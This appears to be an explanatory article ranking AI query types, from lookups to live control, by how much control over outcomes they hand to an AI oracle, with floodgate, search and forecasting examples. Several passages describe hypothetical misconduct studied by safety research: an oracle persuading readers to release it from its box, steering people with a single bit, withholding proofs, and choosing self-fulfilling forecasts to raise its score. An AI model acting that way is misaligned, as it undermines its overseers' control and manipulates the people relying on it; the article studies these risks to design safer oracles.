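# Ranking AI query types by how much control over outcomes they delegate

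## The seven types of query and what it means to delegate an outcome

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only through its answers. People can ask it for a fact, a forecast, advice, a plan, or a program that they then run. These query types differ in how much control they delegate, meaning how far the content of the answer, rather than the asker's later choices, determines the outcome. Most people would guess that delegated control increases steadily from facts to programs, an idea with a long history in engineering.

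### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The main early paper on oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, describes an AI that takes no action in the world apart from answering questions. They were worried about machines far more intelligent than people, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

Two years later, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compared the oracle with two other designs. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate and pursues broad, possibly very long-range goals on its own. Bostrom mostly reserves the word "oracle" for superintelligent systems, but he counts a pocket calculator as a very narrow oracle for arithmetic and an internet search engine as a partial one for general knowledge. In that wider sense, an ordinary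 chatbot is also an oracle, as long as it only answers questions.

The three designs can imitate one another. A genie that receives only questions works as an oracle. An oracle asked for the easiest way to get a command executed could return step-by-step instructions or even the source code for a genie. Bostrom therefore thinks the designs differ less in what they could eventually bring about than in which precautions suit them. Operators can box an oracle, sealing it off from everything except its answer channel. A genie is harder to box, and a sovereign can't be boxed at all. That would make the oracle the safest of the three, except that it also gives its operators great power. Designers could build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence, so Bostrom leaves the safety ranking open.

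The imitation also matters for delegated control. If the same oracle can return a gauge reading for one request and the source code of a genie for another, we can learn very little from the label "oracle" about how much control its users hand over, and we have to look at the request. *Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gets partway there by sorting the designs by goal-directedness and by oversight, the degree to which humans have a continuing say in what the AI does. Delegated control is roughly the reverse of oversight, measured one request at a time.

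### From the answer to the outcome

Someone asks a question, the system answers, the asker decides what to do, and that decision, together with everything else going on in the world, produces an outcome. An oracle directly controls only the answer, but Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, point out that even a perfectly boxed AI can affect the world through its answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes a question-answering language model in a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, with less control and bandwidth than other agents. Other people may also hear a prediction and react to it, which changes the chance that it comes true. Bengio and colleagues raise this concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) even for an oracle that only tries to predict correctly.

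How much control a query delegates depends on how many outcomes the answer can select between, how likely the asker is to act on it, and how much anyone can still check or undo.

If the asker always responds to a given answer in the same way, a system that chooses from a list of *m* answers can bring about at most *m* different outcomes. A system that can only answer yes or no can bring about at most two. Armstrong and O'Rourke base a safety proposal on this limit. Their "low-bandwidth" oracle picks from a fixed list of answers that people have already judged safe. The limit rises quickly over a conversation, though, because *k* answers from a list of *m* make *m* to the power *k* combinations. In their example, designers trust any message of up to five bits but need an answer out of 1,024, so they split the question between two oracles at five bits each. Some of the 1,024 combinations may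 be harmful even if each half is harmless.

Range is measured in outcomes, so a long essay that leaves the reader with the same two options has a range of two. A narrow range can also make an answer nearly useless. Arbital's *Oracle* page, part of an online reference work on AI alignment, lists a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the page, people might be able to build such a system safely, but nobody can see how to save the world with it.

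Adherence is how often, or how closely, people do what an answer advises. An AI that can choose from a wide range of answers still has no control over the outcome if people never follow its advice. When they always follow it fully, their own decision no longer affects the outcome, so advice has the same effect as action. Bostrom makes this point about an oracle that returns a plan with a disastrous flaw. Once the user follows the plan, the result is the same as if the AI had carried it out itself.

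The way people phrase a request hints at how much they mean to delegate. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses "oracle" in a different sense from Bostrom's, for a language model that people treat as an all-knowing authority on personal questions. It sorts such requests by what the user offloads (an interpretation, a moral judgment, a decision, or a script to send or speak) and pairs each with a more modest way of asking. For example, asking the model to decide whether you should quit your job treats it as a decision-maker, while asking for a good place to start treats it as a strategist. In 68,000 prompts from public datasets, oracle-style requests grew more common between 2023 and 2026. Another 52 people, who donated their own chat histories, tended to underestimate how often they made such requests, which suggests that people can hand over a decision without noticing.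 The study covers what people asked for but not what they then did, so it is better evidence about the wish to delegate than about adherence.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility among the characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an AI. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to validate the result. A machine can check a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs expensive human review or a great deal of trust. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the effects. For example, a user can discard a draft email but can't undo sending it. Both limit the harm from a bad answer, but a check can stop it before anyone acts, while an undo helps only afterwards.

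Delegated control is separate from criticality, which Tomašev and colleagues treat as its own characteristic and define as the severity of the consequences if a task goes wrong. A system that picks the background music in a lift may have complete control over something that hardly matters. Their definition of delegation also includes a transfer of authority and responsibility, which delegated control does not require. A person who reads an answer and follows its advice has delegated control over the decision, whoever is formally responsible.

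### One decision, asked seven ways

Suppose a river manager has four floodgates, each of which lets water into a different channel. Heavy rain has fallen upstream, and the choice of gate decides which land floods. The manager can bring this problem to an AI system in seven ways.

| Query type | What the manager asks for | What the manager still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | The water level at the gates now | Judge the risk of a flood, weigh the gates, choose, act |
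| Prediction | A flood forecast for the next two days | Weigh the gates, choose, act |
| Counterfactual forecast | The damage to expect from opening gate 1, gate 2, gate 3 or gate 4 | Compare the four estimates, choose, act |
| Recommendation | Which gate to open | Accept or reject the advice, open the gate |
| Plan | A schedule of openings and closings for the two days | Accept or amend it, carry out each step |
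| Code | A script that runs the gate motors | Review it, start it, stop it if need be |
| Policy | Live control of the gates | Watch, and step in if need be |

The river level and the flood forecast describe the river but not the gates. A counterfactual forecast answers "what would happen if we did X?", so it predicts the effects of different gate options without recommending one. If the manager cares only about total damage, the four estimates are enough to rank the options. If it also matters whether the water reaches a village or a beet field, the manager still has to make a judgment. When the AI gives a recommendation instead, it makes that judgment for the manager.

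A plan is a sequence of steps fixed before the first one is taken. Engineers call this open-loop control, because observations made along the way don't change the steps. Under the schedule, gate 2 closes at noon tomorrow whether or not the rain has stopped. When people carry out the schedule by hand, someone at the gate can look at the river and decide to leave the gate alone. The script may match the schedule line for line, but it runs the motors without anyone making a fresh decision at each step.

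A policy is a rule that picks each next action from what has been observed so far. This is closed-loop control, in which the system reads the gauges, moves a gate, and reads the gauges again. The manager cannot review the gate openings in advance, because they depend on how the river will rise. A script that reads the water level before each movement is both code and a policy, and the manager could install one that an oracle had written. An AI system connected directly to the motors is no longer an oracle in the strict sense, though usage varies. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) also uses the word for systems that pursue goals autonomously or can inspect and change things in an environment.

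### Predictions and problems

One simple way to rank questions by risk is to treat requests for predictions as safer than requests for solutions to problems. Events determine whether a prediction is right, and the asker can wait and compare, whereas a problem may have many solutions and the system chooses among them. Bostrom describes how that choice can go wrong when a powerful search finds a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended.

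Several predictions can together solve a problem. In the floodgate example, each estimate of damage is a prediction, and choosing which gate to open only requires finding the lowest of the four estimates. An operator who allowed prediction queries but forbade problem queries would therefore have blocked the recommendation while still allowing everything needed to produce it.

Predictions can also give an oracle control over outcomes by changing what people do. Suppose the manager publishes a forecast that gate 3 will be open by tomorrow. Farmers along that channel move their cattle out overnight, so by morning gate 3 has become the least damaging gate to open. Armstrong and O'Rourke regard questions like this, where an answer can make an unlikely possibility likely, as the worst to put to an oracle whose answers people read. In such a case the oracle is "not so much describing the outcome,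 but determining it".

How much control a question delegates therefore depends less on whether it is a prediction or a problem than on whether it allows only a few answers, and whether anyone can check the answer and undo its effects. Even a checkable answer offers little protection if the reader acts on it without checking.

### The usual order

Engineers described a similar sequence well before the oracle literature. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided what a machine can take over from a human operator into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. The floodgate queries move through the same sequence in smaller steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly ranks AI agents by the role left to the user, in five levels from operator to observer. At the fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent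 contacts when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs permission. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

Companies that run chatbots now sort real requests along similar lines. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of its 2025 usage study, put 49% of messages under "asking". The United Nations University's account of the same study, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the rest as 40% "doing", where the user wants the model to perform a task, and 11% "expressing". OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work. The split is coarse, since "doing" covers both editing a paragraph and producing a working program.

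Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) comes closer to a test. It rates how much Claude decides for itself in a conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5, and breaks the ratings down by what the conversation produces. Calculations, translations and question-and-answer exchanges score lowest, while apps and websites, games and presentations are among the highest, which fits the usual order. But for 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code, a coding agent, than in Anthropic's chat and Cowork products. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. About two thirds of the overall gap between the products came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The type of output therefore explains only part of how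 much Claude decides, though the ratings cover choices made inside a conversation and leave out what happened in the world afterwards.

The usual order, from least delegated control to most, is: lookup, prediction, counterfactual forecast, recommendation, plan, code, policy. The hypothesis is that, for the same decision and the same asker, each type hands over more control than the one before it. It is easy to imagine exceptions. If the manager has standing orders to open gate 3 whenever the level passes a red line, a lookup fully determines what the manager does, and one wrong reading floods the fields. A live controller has little control over the outcome if it can move a gate only a few centimetres an hour while the manager stands at the manual lever. The order works as a rule of thumb if such cases are rare. If they are common, the type of query is a poor guide, and any ranking has to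 start from range, adherence and the chance to check or undo.

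## Factual lookups: search results and AI summaries

Factual lookups are usually ranked as delegating the least control because the asker seems to keep every decision. Researchers can test this with search engines, which people use for facts every day, by changing what appears on the page and measuring what people do next. Two such experiments found that the display strongly affects which pages people open, but neither measured what people came to believe.

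### Performative power

A search engine answers a question with an ordered list, so its operator makes a choice even when every item on the list is accurate. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure how much such choices matter. They had competition regulators in mind, who struggle to say where a digital platform's market begins and ends. Performative power is the largest average change in people's behaviour that a system's operator can cause by changing its outputs:

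$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_f(u)\right)\right]$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In search advertising |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ | The participants, with $\lvert U \rvert$ their number | All searches, each treated as a separate viewer |
| $F$ | The actions open to the operator | Small changes to the scores that put the ads in order |
| $f$ | One of those actions | Swapping the top two ads on every page |
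| $z(u)$ | What participant $u$ does now | The chance of a click on each ad in the current order |
| $z_f(u)$ | What $u$ would do if the operator took action $f$ | The same chances after the swap |
| dist | How far apart two behaviours are | The differences in those chances, added up |
| $\mathbb{E}$ | The average over chance | The same viewer might click one time and not the next |
| sup | The largest value that any action in $F$ can reach | The most effective reordering |

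Suppose ten people search for a pharmacy, and the operator could switch to either of two other rankings. One would send one person to a different shop, and the other would send three. If dist is 1 when someone changes shop and 0 otherwise, the averages are 0.1 and 0.3, and performative power is the larger of the two, 0.3.

*P* is the largest effect available, so the measured effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues took their example from an earlier study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared ads whose scores had only just won them the top slot with ads that had only just missed it. The top slot brought 0.0048 more clicks per impression (one showing of an ad) than the slot below. An operator who could swap the two ads on every page would have a performative power of at least 0.0048, assuming that the ads one person sees don't affect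 what anyone else clicks. The effect is small in absolute terms, at about one extra click per 208 impressions, but it is a rise of about 21% over the lower slot's average of 0.02326 clicks per impression.

The result depends heavily on what the investigator puts into the formula. For a video site, the participants could be viewers, with $z(u)$ as the time they spend on some genre, or creators, with $z(u)$ as the length and style of their uploads. The same recommendation algorithm could have little power over one group and a lot over the other.

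Hardt and colleagues show that alternatives reduce performative power in a simplified market where people change their behaviour to win a favourable decision from an algorithm. A monopolist's power in this market is at most $2L\Delta\gamma$, where $\Delta\gamma$ is how much more the service is worth to people than their best outside option, and $L$ converts the cost of changing behaviour into distance. If an equally good option exists, $\Delta\gamma$ is zero and so is the power. In a related model, competition between two interchangeable firms is enough to reduce each firm's power to zero.

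### Reordering search results

Two years later, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power directly on Google and Bing in *An engine not a camera*. The background was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros in 2017 for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its search results while giving its own service a prominent box.

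The researchers had no access to either company's algorithm, so they wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly chose between the normal page and one of several altered versions. It could hide or reorder items but never added any, and it took about 40 milliseconds to run. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks during ordinary browsing, of which 45,625 remained after the researchers cleaned the data.

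| Change to the page | Effect on clicks |
|---|---|
| Google: swap results 1 and 2 | Result 1's click rate falls from 43% to 24% |
| Google: swap results 1 and 3 | Result 1's click rate falls by 27 percentage points, more than half |
| Google: swap results 2 and 3 | Result 2 loses about 39% of its clicks |
| Google: hide Shopping boxes | Result 1 gets 23% fewer clicks with the box than without it |
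| Google: hide ads and Shopping boxes | Result 1 gets 44% fewer clicks with them than without them |
| Google: hide ads and boxes, and swap results 1 and 2 | The swap costs result 1 slightly more clicks than the ads and boxes do |
| Bing: swap results 1 and 2 | A larger fall than on Google, but from only about 600 searches |

The three rows on ads and boxes cover only searches where Google would normally show a Shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the total. On those searches, a result that dropped from first to second place on a page with ads and a Shopping box got 66% fewer clicks than it would have had in first place on a page without them.

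Whichever result came first got the most clicks in every ordering the researchers tried, so people either lacked firm preferences or didn't read every result. Relevance still mattered, since Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it there.

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample may not be typical of search users. However, the Commission's decision reported an effect of similar size for a two-place demotion in the United Kingdom, which makes the Google estimates more credible. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues advise caution about the Bing result.

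They also estimated how much control over clicks might affect a business that depends on them. Suppose a shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the page can remove 66% of the clicks from the top result and a fifth less than that from the second, a cautious figure for both is 0.8 × 0.66, or about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's referrals. The effect would be smaller for a site that gets more of its visitors by other routes.

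### Removing AI summaries

With a list of links, the searcher has to open a page and find the answer. Google's AI Overviews, AI-generated summaries that usually appear above the links, give the answer directly, which makes them more like an oracle.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested what happens when these summaries are removed. Between 7 and 27 January 2026, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone installed a Chrome extension that recorded up to two weeks of browsing, and data collection ended on 10 February. The researchers randomly assigned 396 people to the normal Google page, 374 to a version in which the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, and 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

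Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the normal page, with the summary, made an average of 0.38 clicks on unpaid links to outside websites, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people who saw the page without it. The summaries also raised the share of searches that ended without any such click from 54% to 72%, a relative increase of 33%. On searches that didn't trigger a summary, the two groups made almost the same number of clicks (0.63 and 0.66), which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Across all searches, clicks to outside sites were about 19% lower on the normal page.

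The two groups made about the same number of searches and clicked on sponsored links and Google's own pages about as often, though the data could have missed small differences in those clicks. At the end, both groups were equally satisfied with Google, rated the quality of its information and the ease of finding it equally highly, and did not differ in their trust in AI-generated information. More than 95% of each group had not noticed any change to the page or were unsure.

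The position of the summary seems to matter a great deal. Removing it raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search when it would have appeared at the very top, but hardly changed them when it would have appeared lower down. However, Google decides where the summary goes, so the two sets of searches may involve different kinds of questions.

The effect also varied between people. Removing the summary added about 0.28 clicks per search among participants who were comfortable with AI tools and about 0.15 among the rest, and the effect was larger for people above the median age of 37. That may mean these groups more often accept the summary as a full answer. But the effect did not differ significantly between participants with more trust in AI-generated information and the others. A difference would be expected if belief in the summary were the main reason for not clicking.

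People in AI Mode clicked through least, at 0.36 clicks per search, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. Many people in that group removed or bypassed the extension, so the comparison is only exploratory.

### From clicks to beliefs

Hardt and colleagues warn that it takes further argument to conclude from power over people that they are harmed. Further argument is also needed to conclude from people's clicks that they have delegated control.

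If someone looks up the boiling point of ethanol and the top two results both give 78 °C, swapping them changes which publisher gets the visit. That may matter a lot to the publishers, but the searcher learns the same number. Reporting the boiling point also can't change it, whereas some forecasts can affect the outcomes they predict. If someone looks up whether a food supplement works, the top two pages may disagree, and their order could determine what the searcher believes. The click data from Google and Bing can't separate these cases because the extension, to protect privacy, didn't store searches or the sites people visited.

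A missing click is even harder to interpret. Someone who reads an AI Overview and opens nothing may have believed it, or may have dismissed it and given up. Agarwal and Sen asked participants about their search experience and general attitude to AI, but not about what they learned from any particular search or how they used it.

Their experiment also compared a summary with no summary. Delegated control depends on the content of the answer, so a more direct test would show people different summaries on the same subject and record what they then believed or did. The formula for performative power could be used for this test, since $z(u)$ can be a click, a belief or a purchase.

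Even then, an average could hide rare but serious effects. If a wrong figure for a drug dose changes what one reader in 10,000 takes, and dist is 1 for that reader and 0 for everyone else, the average effect is 0.0001, even though that reader may have followed the answer completely.

The drop in clicks is better evidence that searchers check less than that they believe the summaries. A searcher who opens two pages can notice that they disagree, while one who stops at the summary has only Google's version. AI Overviews therefore probably increase the control delegated by people who act on what they read. Nobody has measured by how much, and the increase may be small if the pages they skipped contain the same information.

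### The provability oracle

Some lookups give an AI system almost nothing to choose. Arbital's *Oracle* page describes an extreme case, the Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, which AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky devised and which is named after the standard axioms of set theory. People pick a theorem in advance, and the AI looks for a proof and passes anything it finds to a separate checking program. Nobody reads the proof, and people learn only whether the checker accepted it.

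The checker's yes-or-no answer is one bit of information, and the AI only partly controls it. If the checker works properly, the AI can't get a "yes" for a theorem that has no proof, whatever its goals. It can only turn a "yes" into a "no", by withholding a proof it has found. People can limit the damage by reading "no" as "no proof found" rather than "false".

Yudkowsky reached this design by imagining an argument in which one side keeps adding restrictions to make a question-answering AI safe, and the other keeps finding ways for a very intelligent system to get around them. Limiting the answer to one bit is not enough, because if people ask which of two policies is better and can't check the reply, the AI could use that bit to steer them towards a future that suits it. A proof is safer because a simple program can verify it, however clever or hostile the system that wrote it.

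The system would do little for Yudkowsky's field, where the hard part is usually working out which theorem to prove. An AI that could suggest theorems would help more, but it could also choose from a far wider range of answers and use its suggestions to influence how people build later systems.

One bit can still have large consequences if people have tied a decision to it. Suppose engineers will install new software for the floodgates only if the oracle confirms a proof that the software never opens two gates at once. The AI could delay safe software by withholding the proof, but it couldn't get approval for software that might open two gates at once.

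### The factors of a key

The prime factors of a number are a plain fact, like a boiling point, but knowing them can let someone read another person's secrets. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on a public number *N*, the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. To encrypt a message, the sender raises it to a public power *e* and keeps the remainder after dividing by *N*. The owner of the key reverses this with a private power *d*, for which *e* × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1). Anyone who knows *p* and *q* can quickly calculate *d*.

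With *N* = 33 and *e* = 3, for example, the message 4 becomes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) is 20 and that *d* is 7, because 3 × 7 = 21. Raising 31 to the power 7 and dividing by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

RSA keys are safe only because factoring very large numbers is hard. The largest RSA number publicly factored so far is RSA-896, which has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit prime factors, which he found with Claude on 19 September 2026. According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, the work used idle graphics processors, and conventional computers still cannot break 2,048-bit keys. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still listed 896 bits as the public record on 1 December and estimated that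 a 2,048-bit number would be about 35 billion times harder to factor. Keys of 1,024 bits, an older size, are less secure. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents found two ways to make attacks on these keys cheaper.

RSA-896 is a challenge number, one of a set that, as *New RSA number factored* explains, exists to gauge how secure RSA is, so its factors don't unlock anything. Much smaller numbers can matter more if someone has used them as keys. In *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes using a desktop computer to factor two 512-bit keys from the 1990s, in about 30 hours each. The keys had belonged to a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. One of them let him issue certificates that the 1999 browser Netscape 4.51 would accept. He could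 once have used these to impersonate any secure website to people using that browser, but by his account nobody still relies on it.

Weak keys also turn up in more recent software. In *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials*, Ryan (2026) recovered 603 private RSA keys from badly generated public keys that he and Hanno Böck had found in the wild. They traced many of the weak keys to a bug in old versions of CompleteFTP, a file-transfer program. Anyone with a key's factors could impersonate a server that still used it.

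Factoring therefore shows that a factual answer can be high-stakes, since the same kind of answer can do nothing or break someone's security, depending on who relies on the key. It is weaker evidence that lookups delegate much control to an AI system. Only one pair of primes is correct, and anyone can check it by multiplying, so the system can choose only whether to provide it. The person who asked gains power over the key's owner but still decides whether to use it, unless they have already written a program that uses the factors as soon as they arrive.

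## Predictions: an oracle that forecasts company profits

Unlike a number's prime factors, a company's profit next year can change because of a forecast, since investors and customers who read it can act on it before the year is over. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two kinds of oracle with this problem in mind. They tested one on 26 invented companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts, and the numbers are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much each prediction changes a company's profit.

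### Paying only for unread answers

They pessimistically assumed that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it earns the highest possible reward if it gets out of its box, and that at least one message it could write would persuade its readers to let it out. If the operators always switched it off before reading its answer, it would have no reason to write that message, but also no reason to write a good answer.

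Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. It relies on a rare, random occasion called an erasure event:

1. The operators ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
2. Most of the time, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.
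3. Occasionally an erasure event happens instead, and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is a proper scoring rule. In this setting, that means a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who reports the true expected value. The most familiar one is $-(F-o)^2$, the squared error with a minus sign.

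Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so its expected value is 6. Under squared error, an answer of 6 always gets a penalty of 4. An answer of 8 gets a penalty of 0 half the time and 16 the other half, which averages 8. The absolute error would not work as a proper scoring rule, because answers of 4, 6 and 8 would all get an average penalty of 2.

Since the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, it does best by reporting $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of *F* given that an erasure event *E* happens. Its answer can't change that value, because nobody sees the answer when *E* happens. The escape message also becomes worthless, because the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero if people read it, and nobody reads it if an erasure event happens. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system that scores it.

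### Twenty-six companies

In the experiment, the companies are numbered from 1 to 26, and company *i* earns a profit of 26 − *i* if nobody reads the prediction, so profits run from 25 down to 0. When people read the prediction, they partly make it come true, and a company that would have earned *p* earns 0.7*p* + 0.6*o* instead.

The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from rounds with an erasure event. Its error fell to zero in those rounds but not in the others, because it was predicting what each company would earn if nobody knew the prediction.

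For a company with an undisturbed profit of 6, different predictions would have these effects:

| Prediction | Profit once people have read it |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 0 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 6 (the counterfactual oracle's answer) | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 16.2 |

The only prediction that comes true satisfies *o* = 0.7*p* + 0.6*o*, which gives *o* = 1.75*p*, or 10.5 when *p* is 6. The counterfactual oracle answers 6 instead, and the company earns 30% more than predicted, as does every other company. The gap is therefore largest for the first company, which would have earned 25 and ends up with 32.5.

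Each extra unit of prediction raises profit by 0.6, whatever led the oracle to give that answer. An oracle that gained from high profits could predict 20 and raise the company's profit to 16.2. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing by doing so, which removes its incentive to steer, but its answers still have as much influence as anyone else's would. Armstrong and O'Rourke chose the figures 0.7 and 0.6, so the experiment illustrates the design but is not evidence of how strongly real forecasts affect profits.

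### Rewarding forecasts that people read

Rewarding the oracle for accurate predictions that people have read would be simpler. It would do little harm with these companies, since 10.5 is the only prediction with no error. A system that started at 6 and used each year's result as its next forecast would move through 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53 towards 10.5.

Other cases have several predictions that come true. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast worries them. If the AI announces a probability *p*, the true probability becomes

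$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Depositors would much prefer 10%, but a proper scoring rule doesn't take that into account. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast by the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a run and 0 for no run. An accurate forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09. If the AI announces that a run is certain, the true probability rises to 94.6% and the average penalty is only 0.054, the lowest available. The AI would therefore get its best score with an inaccurate forecast that makes a run very likely.

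*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same danger on a larger scale, where an AI might maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions by making the world more predictable.

Better scoring rules solve only part of the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards an inaccurate forecast more than an accurate one, even when only one accurate forecast exists. For questions with two possible outcomes, they found rules that keep the error as small as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how sharply the outcome responds to the forecast. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

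Another remedy is to treat the last outcome as fixed while updating the forecast, as in the sequence from 6 to 10.5. The forecasts then settle on one that comes true, and the starting point determines which. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while one of 70% drifts up to 90%. The system no longer chooses an outcome to improve its score, but a carelessly chosen starting point could still ruin the bank.

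### Accurate forecasts that do harm

Some forecasts become false because people act on them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. A forecast of 80% therefore leads to no outbreak and a forecast of 20% leads to a certain one, so no single number is correct. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem by making a separate forecast for each response, which is a different type of query.

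A counterfactual oracle would still give a clear answer. If officials act only if they read a warning, the oracle predicts an outbreak, they respond, and the outbreak never comes. The prediction turns out false but serves its purpose. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, argues that people who ask about future risks want this kind of self-negating prophecy.

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that an accurate forecast exists if small changes in it cause only small changes in the outcome. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that even without that condition, an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that are right on average if it may choose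 between forecasts at random.

In the Covid example, the forecaster could toss a coin and announce either 49% or 51%. Outbreaks would then happen half the time, matching the average forecast of 50%. The officials would be no better informed, and the coin toss would determine whether people fell ill. Perdomo also proved that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

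Accurate predictions can even hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict survival and treats the patients predicted to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions, so they lose the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They then die sooner, as predicted, and the model appears to separate them from the other patients better than before.

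The same researchers proved, in a simplified setting, that if a model's predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, then using it changed nothing. A good record after deployment is therefore a poor guide to how much control a prediction had over the outcome. Nobody may have acted on the prediction, or acting on it may have made it come true.

Retraining can make such errors worse. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) compare two hospital models. One predicts death, and doctors may withdraw life-saving care from patients with a poor forecast. If some of those patients die as a result, a model trained on the new records will overestimate the risk for similar patients. The other predicts which patients will soon return to hospital, so that staff can arrange follow-up care. When the care works, the retrained model underestimates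 the risk for patients who may not receive it.

### Ranges and written rules

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual oracle's answer assumes nobody will read it, which is false once someone does. An investor who wants to know what the company will actually earn needs the figure 7.8, and could only work it out from the oracle's 6 by knowing how strongly everyone else will react.

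Heitzig instead proposes that the oracle forecast what will happen when people read its answer, but not be allowed to choose among the predictions that would come true. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove correct. Giving any single answer would be making a decision about her company, so the oracle reports a set of values according to a rule fixed in advance.

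In the simplest case, the set is a range. One end is what would happen if the oracle gave no answer, and the other is the self-fulfilling value that people would reach from there by asking repeatedly. This requires that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and that the reaction to a range always falls within the span of reactions to the single values in it. If investors behave that way, the oracle would report a profit of 6 to 10.5 for the company in the table.

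The founder's case is harder because wide ranges unsettle her. The smallest set that meets Heitzig's conditions runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer runs from 10% to 90%. Heitzig calls the choice between them "a real modelling decision". The oracle no longer makes this choice. Whoever makes it will determine whether the founder hears that her company could do very well.

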